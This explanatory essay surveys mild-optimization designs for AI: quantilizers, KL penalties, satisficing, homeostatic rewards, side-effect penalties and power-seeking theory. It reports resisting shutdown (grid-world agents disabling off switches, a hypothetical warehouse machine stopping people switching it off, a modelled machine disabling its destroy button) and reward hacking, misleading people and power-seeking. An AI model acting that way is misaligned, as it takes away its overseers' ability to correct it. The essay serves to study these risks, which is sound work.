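Developers can limit how far a system departs from behaviour they trust, even if they can't tell where more optimization will start to do harm. Researchers call such designs *mild optimization*. They seem similar to Bateson's advice, and some copy homeostasis directly. But fishery managers leave extra fish in the sea for a known purpose, whereas many of these designs restrict a system without being meant to prevent any particular danger.

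### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015. It starts from a trusted *base distribution* of actions, such as everything a person might do, weighted by how likely the person is to do it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q, keeping their relative weights. When q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it comes closer to a maximizer limited to actions in that distribution.

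MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose a human trader might draw up any of 100,000 plans, all equally likely, and one of them would crash the market. If that plan also makes the most money, a maximizer will choose it. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the 1,000 most profitable plans, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the plan that causes the crash.

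The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. If the base takes action a with probability p(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most p(a)/q, because keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of the base)

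Multiplying the trader's 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash by 1/q, which is 100, again gives 1 in 1,000. Nobody has to know which plan is harmful or why.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates this as a guarantee about overall performance. If the base does k points of hidden harm on average, the quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose the base's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and k is 1:

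| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 50% | 58 | 2 | 56 |
| 20% | 64 | 5 | 59 |
| 10% | 68 | 10 | 58 |
| 1% | 77 | 100 | −23 |

The guarantee is highest at a moderate q, so the amount of optimization has an optimum here in Bateson's sense. But that optimum depends on k. If the base did only 0.01 points of hidden harm, a q of 1% would guarantee about 76. The guarantees are also worst cases, and the true value at a q of 1% could be close to 77 even when k is 1.

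### Where the guarantee gives out

How well the bound limits harm depends on how safe the base distribution is. Thomas and Uminsky point out that a quantilizer gives up some of its score and that using one requires people who understand what a safe base looks like.

The cap also applies to good actions. Suppose managers who see a certain set of survey results would close the fishery one time in 10,000. A quantilizer based on their decisions, with q = 1%, would close it at most one time in 100, even if the results showed that a collapse was coming.

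The bound weakens quickly when the machine chooses many times. If q is 10% at each step, each step can make an action ten times as likely as under the base, so a particular sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as likely. If a person would complete a disastrous sequence one time in 100,000, the bound no longer rules out the machine doing it every time. Ranking whole five-step plans and choosing once restores the tenfold limit, but the machine then gets a plan from the top tenth of plans instead of an action from the top tenth at every step. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to many steps by assuming, roughly, that hidden costs at different steps are independent, and gives an efficient way to calculate the result. But many of the disasters that matter come from combinations of steps, as when a forester plants the same species on every hillside.

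Demski and Garrabrant further object that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once, like the fishery whose catch stayed level almost until the fish ran out. They also think that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers when it improves itself or makes new agents. MIRI's announcement is more hopeful, because a quantilizer will seldom hand its decisions to a maximizer if the base seldom does. But that depends on whose actions make up the base, since AI engineers train optimizers all the time.

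### What happens in practice

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed objectives. A car that was supposed to reach a finish line scored points for moving right. A one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward scored points for leaning forward. The pinball game kept its normal score, but a player could raise it by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the better-scoring attempts among the 380 to 3,835 that humans made at each game.

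In all three games, programs that simply maximized the flawed score did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only with the hopping robot, at q = 1%. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, so the designer would have done better to ignore the objective. The theory didn't predict this pattern. Its guarantee applies only when the part of the value missing from the objective can't be large and positive, which was true of the pinball game but not of the robot.

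Language-model developers already use a method with a similar cap. In best-of-n, a reward model picks one of n answers, and no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1%. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a version that adds noise to the selection. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, exploitation of those errors grows without limit as n increases in the ordinary method, but only up to a fixed amount in the noisy version. The noise also limits improvement. When it is as large as the spread of the errors, the chosen answers can beat the original model's answers in at most 76% of comparisons, as judged by the reward model's scores. Halving the noise raises that ceiling to 92% but doubles the exploitation.

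A more common method is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually measured by KL divergence. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the best possible result under such a penalty. The probability of each output x is proportional to

p(x) × e^(R(x)/β)

where p(x) is its probability under the reference, R(x) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. This has no fixed cap like 1/q. Let β be 1, and suppose that the trader's other 99,999 plans all score the same. If the plan that crashes the market scores 10 points more, the penalized system chooses it 18% of the time. If it scores 20 points more, the figure is 99.98%. A large enough error in the score overwhelms the penalty.

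Keeping the divergence below a limit is safer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the evaluator's errors lie within a range of width M, a divergence of d can add at most M√(d/2) to the average error. With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 adds at most 0.1, but at a divergence of 2 the bound is 1, the full range, so it is useless. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the system gets better at the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that a limit on KL divergence keeps cheating rare only if the limit is small and the reference model rarely cheats to begin with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a strong penalty ties the system to a reference that may not be very good and a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

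### Goals that can be met

Another approach is to give the machine a goal that defines how much is enough. Simon's satisficing is one version. For example, a machine that has to keep 1,000 boxes in a warehouse might get the full score for 1,000 and nothing extra for 1,001, so it has no reason to keep adding boxes without limit.

It doesn't remove every reason for extreme behaviour. If the machine maximizes its expected marks, it maximizes the probability that the boxes are there. It might have miscounted, so it counts again. It can then install a second camera, then guards, then something to stop people from switching it off before the next inspection. Each step adds some certainty, though less than the last, so the machine will stop only if it loses marks for effort. The fishery manager who aimed for a 99.99% chance of success had the same problem.

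A machine that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success doesn't need to search for a better one after finding a plan that passes. But this rule also allows extreme plans that pass, such as building a maximizer to do the job. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution of plans, at least makes it unlikely that a plan rare in that distribution will be chosen.

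In simple settings, a machine can be trained to hit a target. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, trained a single program to finish the video game Pong with whatever score they asked for, within a range. They had to keep giving the program its total reward so far, because the right move depends on how much more is needed. The program still optimizes how close it gets to the target.

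Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a milder change: training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing value. If a system valued money at the square root of the amount, for example, it would take a certain $40 (worth 6.3 to it) over an even chance of $100 or nothing (worth 5). The article argues that such a system would stay useful if its goals turned out well, and that if they turned out badly, it would often prefer a modest payment to a small chance of successful rebellion. More money is still always better for this system, though each extra dollar matters less, so its goal resembles income rather than calcium, which is harmful in excess. In a reply to a reader at Forethought, one of the writers called training a quantilizer "an open problem". Risk aversion also needs a training method, and the article only sketches some.

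### Machines with needs

The closest parallel to Bateson's idea comes from the study of animals. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) define reward as whatever fulfils a physiological need. They prove that an animal seeking such rewards is also seeking physiological stability.

For example, suppose an animal's *drive* is the sum of the squared distances of its supplies from their set points, and its reward is the amount by which its drive falls. An animal that lacks 3 units of water and 1 of food has a drive of 9 + 1 = 10. Drinking a unit of water cuts the drive to 5, for a reward of 5, while eating a unit of food earns a reward of only 1. Until the animal drinks, no amount of food can bring its drive below 9. Once it has reached both set points, another unit of water raises its drive, so the reward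 is negative. The formula therefore covers two of Bateson's claims, that each good has a best amount and that one good can't replace another.

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built simple grid worlds to test whether AI systems can handle goals like these. In one, the agent loses points if it has too little or too much food or drink. In another, food grows back more slowly as it gets scarce, and not at all once it is gone. Others add gold and silver, which the agent can always use more of but has to collect in balance. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimization and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. That is plausible for the amount of food an agent seeks, but the warehouse machine shows that the agent can still have an incentive to take extreme actions to be more certain of having that amount.

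In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on similar tasks in ten trials of 100 steps each. The models mostly held one quantity near a target. With two targets, they often behaved sensibly for many steps and then started raising a quantity without limit, although they had clearly understood the instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models' effective goal drifts towards maximizing one measure. Some of the failures look more like a model copying its own recent moves, a pattern the paper also reports. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The tests show how well the models followed a bounded goal over a long run. They don't show whether training on homeostatic rewards makes a system safer, because neither model had such training.

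### The reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained a learner on such rewards. The learner had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It got up to 1 point for finishing, depending on speed. It also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking something up, and opening or closing the door. Each need started at 0.5 and grew with time. The drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each reward for relieving needs equals the fall in drive, so these rewards add up over an attempt to the starting drive minus the final drive, which cannot exceed 0.75.

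Metoyer then gave some learners an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Total relief is capped, so repeating this action over and over shouldn't be worthwhile. In every layout Metoyer checked, the best route that solved the task included one or two resets before continuing to the goal. It earned at least 1.46 points, nearly twice the most possible without solving the task.

The learners solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs when they had the button that reset their needs, and in 71 of 80 when they didn't. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. Needs helped learners that couldn't reset them. In one comparison, learners without needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, those with needs succeeded in all 20, and those with needs and a button succeeded in 1.

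Learners solved the task again when each button press lost them enough points. With penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point per press, they solved it in 1, 3, 20 and 20 of 20 runs, respectively. Metoyer had predicted only about 3 solved runs at a penalty of 0.1.

In some settings these learners pressed the button less often than random choice would have, and their behaviour stayed close to random overall, so they were not addicted to it. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that almost random behaviour already kept the needs low enough to collect most of the available relief, which left little to learn from. The experiments cover only two small tasks and one learning method. They show that limiting the reward doesn't guarantee that a learner will do its job. But a machine that wanders with its needs satisfied is useless rather than dangerous, so the experiments are not evidence of a runaway.

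### Margins, set points and ordinary behaviour

Animals got their set points through natural selection, which removed those that defended a badly wrong temperature. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes homeostatic parameters as "not arbitrarily defined" but fundamental to whether the agent can survive and function. But a designer chooses a machine's set points, and the warehouse machine would run just as well with a target of 3,000 boxes. If the target is wrong, other people suffer the consequences and the machine gets no sign of the error. Fishery agencies had the same problem when they set their target stocks too low. With homeostatic rewards, the difficult choice is what to hold steady rather than what to maximize, and Ashby's equations show that holding the wrong variable steady can wreck a system.

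Ecology better supports leaving a margin when the model may be wrong, as fishery managers do when they keep a stock above the level that gives the maximum yield. But those managers know that the danger is in catching too many fish. A quantilizer moves towards ordinary behaviour, which is safer only if ordinary behaviour is safe. One based on the decisions of nineteenth-century Saxon foresters would probably have planted spruce, and would have favoured the plantings with the highest expected yield. Those foresters' record looked good for generations, so anyone who used it to estimate the hidden harm would have set k much too low.

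A more direct way to leave a margin is to mark down options whose value is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious score that, for normally distributed uncertainty, equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β, where a smaller β means more caution. Suppose a forester expects spruce to be worth 10, with a variance of 16, and a mixed wood 8, with a variance of 1. With β = 1, the cautious scores are 2 and 7.5, so the forester plants the mixed wood without choosing at random or copying anyone. This works only if the forester knows how uncertain the value of spruce is, which the yield tables did not record.

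The case for random choice rests on that kind of ignorance. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that sometimes gets falsely high readings of its reward. If 10 out of 1,000 high-scoring situations are false, a maximizer may choose one of them, while a robot that picks among all 1,000 at random gets a genuine one 99% of the time. This works without identifying the false readings, as long as most are true. It is a sound reason to optimize less, but it comes from probability and doesn't depend on ecology. Ecology adds evidence that harms left out of the objective can be large, slow to appear and hard to reverse, which is a reason to choose a larger q in systems like forests and fisheries.

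Optimizing less reduces a machine's usefulness most when people want it to do something they can't. If one human attempt in a billion at a hard mathematical problem would succeed, a quantilizer with q = 1% succeeds at most once in ten million tries. When a program can check every line of a proof, there is little hidden harm to guard against, and limiting optimization wastes most of the machine's ability. The argument for optimizing less is much stronger for a machine that sets fishing quotas, because its objective leaves out more and a collapsed fish stock may not recover.

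## Can flexibility itself be made an objective?

A machine that sets fishing quotas could destroy options that its designers never thought to protect, so the designers might reward it for keeping options open. Bateson's theory seems to support this, since he thought systems fail when they run out of flexibility. But in the Radical Software version of his New York paper, he asked "flexibility for what?" and warned that flexibility is "not an absolute value to be pursued for its own sake".

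Bateson's answer was the handing down of a culture. He contrasted this with a 1964 book in which the architect Christopher Alexander designs an Indian village for 600 people and takes their culture as given. Bateson objected that the finished village would perpetuate that culture, whatever its faults. He admitted that his own paper had raised more questions than he could answer.

### The value of waiting

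Economists can answer Bateson's question for a single decision. Suppose a town can drain a wetland to get farmland worth 10, or keep the wetland, which has an equal chance of turning out to be worth 18 or 0. The wetland's average value is 9, so a town that has to decide now should drain it. A town that can wait until it knows the wetland's value will keep it if it is worth 18 and drain it otherwise, for an average of (18 + 10)/2 = 14. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than 4. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the general argument in 1974, and economists call the extra value from being able to wait *option value*.

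The town gains from waiting because it can't undo the draining. If it could restore the wetland for 2, draining now would be worth 16 half the time and 10 the other half, or 13 on average, so waiting would add only 1. Waiting would add nothing if the wetland's two possible values were 18 and 12, because the town would keep it either way.

In this calculation, flexibility has value only because of the figures 18, 10 and 0, which the town has to know in advance. If the wetland might be worth 18 because it prevents floods, but nobody in the town has thought of floods, the calculation won't protect it.

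### The longer menu

People often want to keep options open without being able to say what for. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) modeled a person who first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. This person likes any menu at least as much as the same menu with items removed, and may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that, under a further condition, such a person chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes.

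Ahn and Sarver (2013) illustrate this with a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak. If each is equally likely, and the dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4, a menu with one dish is worth 7 on average and a menu with both is worth 10. A soup worth 5 in either mood adds nothing to the menu with both, because she would never choose it. Kreps's further condition is roughly that an item that adds nothing to a menu also adds nothing when the menu gets longer. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that without this condition one can still represent the person as uncertain about future tastes, but also as extremely pessimistic.

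The theorem captures part of Bateson's budget of flexibility, because the value of one option depends on which others are available. But it takes the diner's menus as given, so it leaves out how the budget shrinks. Bateson wanted to know how meeting one demand removes ways of meeting the next. The diner also needs only one dish, while an animal has to meet all its demands at once. The theorem also leaves out the loss of options through disuse, since a dish stays on the menu even if she never orders it.

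A person's choice of menu also doesn't reveal why she wants the flexibility. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard models can't separate tastes from beliefs. Someone who insists on having steak available may think she will probably want it, or she may think she probably won't but would want it very much if she did.

Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen events. But people can still keep the wrong options, and Ahn and Sarver work out when someone's choice of menus completely overlooks a taste she will turn out to have. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) also allows for people who sometimes prefer a shorter menu, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant that doesn't serve steak. Bateson would have recognized this preference, since he thought some variables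 should hold steady.

### Penalizing lost options

AI researchers have tried to protect options without listing what each one is for. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

penalty = (1/n) Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

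where the sum runs over all n possible states s. Here c is the current state, b is a baseline state for comparison, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it is already there. In a world with 100 states, an action that puts 5 of them completely out of reach might have a penalty of 0.05, and one that puts 60 out of reach a penalty of 0.6. A simpler measure, which asks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would give both the maximum penalty of 1 if neither could be undone.

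Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, including one where an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. Whichever way the agent pushed the box, it couldn't restore the exact starting arrangement, so the simpler measure gave it no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

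Two other worlds had a conveyor belt. In one, the belt carried sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent just had to walk to a goal. In the other, the belt carried a vase towards a fall, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. The results depended on the baseline:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | Agent takes the sushi away from the customer | Agent rescues the vase |
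| The world if the agent had never acted | Agent leaves the sushi alone | In some versions, agent rescues the vase, then puts it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent rescues the vase |

The first baseline has the fault that Bateson found in Alexander's village, because it treats whatever exists now as worth preserving. The third did best, but it depends on inaction being harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty by comparison.

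*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which uses goals in place of states. The designer picks some extra goals, and the agent receives a penalty for changing how well it could achieve them. Unlike the formula above, the penalty usually counts gains as well as losses. If an action raises the agent's ability to achieve one goal from 5 to 8 and lowers its ability to achieve another from 5 to 4, the total change is 4, although the loss is only 1.

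An agent that disables its own off switch can achieve more than if it did nothing and was switched off, so disabling the switch counts as a gain. With the second baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. However, counting gains also discourages useful changes.

The extra goals can be random. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that agents in grid worlds avoided side effects when given randomly chosen extra goals, without being told what counted as a side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, concluded that both penalties needed more research before they would work in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then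 found that an agent in that environment could do its task and avoid many side effects with only one random extra goal.

Designers still have to choose how strong to make the penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that the original method gave designers no principled way to choose the strength and no guarantee about how often harm would occur. It also required them to calculate the best possible result for every extra goal. Overman and Bayati's alternative uses scores from several overseers and adjusts the penalty's strength as harms occur.

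According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested agents built on language models for unwanted side effects instead of training the agents to avoid them. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions into five classes by what someone could restore or compensate for afterwards. By default, the system asks for approval before actions in the three higher classes. Even simple actions can be hard to classify, since restoring a saved copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work. The proposal also treats reversibility as separate from severity, because an action can be easy to undo and still do harm before it is undone.

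### Options and power

Unlike a penalty for change, which gives an agent a reason to leave things alone, a reward for the agent's own options gives it a reason to acquire more. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power roughly as the average reward an agent could get from a given position, across many possible goals. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state and averages 1/2. One that can stay in the better of two states averages 2/3, and one that can pick the best of nine averages 9/10.

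"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments, keeping options open is the best policy for most goals. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states, including being switched off, and the states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being switched off is best in only two of the six possible orders. With 100 final states and 100 different rewards, it is best in one of every 100 orders. These agents keep options open only as a means to their goals. An agent rewarded for its own options would have a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its other goals were.

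Turner and colleagues caution that their theorems cover perfectly optimal behaviour, which trained systems rarely achieve, and don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Gaining power can also be a detour, and in one of their examples the more powerful of two moves is the best choice only a third of the time. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. Its results also apply to some satisficers and quantilizers, so optimizing less doesn't necessarily prevent power-seeking.

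Turner has since become more critical of the first paper. On his website, TurnTrout, he strongly faults it for treating reward as what a trained system aims for. Rewards shape a system during training, but the system may end up pursuing something else. He also considers the paper's focus on optimal policies misleading when thinking about how to align AI.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to counting options at all. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If agents would go, the danger is easy to avoid. If they would not go, because Dreamland's states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will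 do. The same objection applies to any design that rewards a machine for the number of options it has.

Thorstad also says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, arguing that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But Tarsney proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power unless its goals are known. He expects the theory to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) accepts that a real safety concern remains after such critiques, but says they change what researchers need to show with evidence.

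### Whose options?

A designer could reward a machine for preserving people's options instead of its own, but one person's options may limit another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested an assistant that tried to increase one user's control over a small simulated world. In 106 of 110 layouts, it reduced a bystander's control. When the assistant tried to increase both people's control, the bystander's rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less.

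In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective that covers a whole population. They measure each person's power by how many different goals that person could achieve and how reliably. With the setting they prefer, a goal the person has an even chance of achieving counts a quarter as much as one they are certain to achieve. They then combine everyone's power, giving more weight to people who have little.

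One number, ξ, sets how much more weight those people get. Suppose everyone can choose between two goals, and a change would leave one person with no choice. When ξ is 3, no gain to seven other people can make up for that loss, but a large enough gain to eight can. Someone has to choose ξ, and they can't work out mathematically whether seven is the right number.

Heitzig and Potham use simple models to work out how a machine built to protect people's options would behave, and leave experiments to later work. The machine would probably let people pause it, but in most cases it would remove their option to destroy it by disabling its destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive them of the machine's help. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if that helped them achieve more, or gain power for itself through discoveries that only it could understand.

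### Too many options

Maximizing the number of options can repeat the error Bateson described, because people can have too many. In Heitzig and Potham's model, someone choosing from a long menu makes more mistakes. Suppose she is e³ (about 20) times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular one of the others. Her power in the model is then greatest, at 2.4 bits, with about 19 options, when she gets what she wants about half the time. With 100 options, it falls to 1.5 bits.

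This measure avoids one harm from having too many options, but Heitzig and Potham expect it to miss important aspects of power, and maximizing it fully might push those aspects to bad values. They therefore have the machine favour actions that score well without always taking the highest-scoring one.

The number of options can also stay the same while the options change. Krakovna and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment might not change, but the customer would have nothing to eat. They add that an agent maximizing empowerment would have a reason to interfere with other people's actions.

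Penalizing lost options is closer to Bateson's advice, because an agent that has lost no options has no reason to seek more. But the agent can still protect too many options. Krakovna and colleagues want it to break eggs when someone asks for an omelette, just as Bateson wanted societies to use flexibility for changes they need, but it will do so only if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. Relative reachability also gives every state equal weight, even those nobody wants. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from people, who would then have to decide which options are worth keeping.
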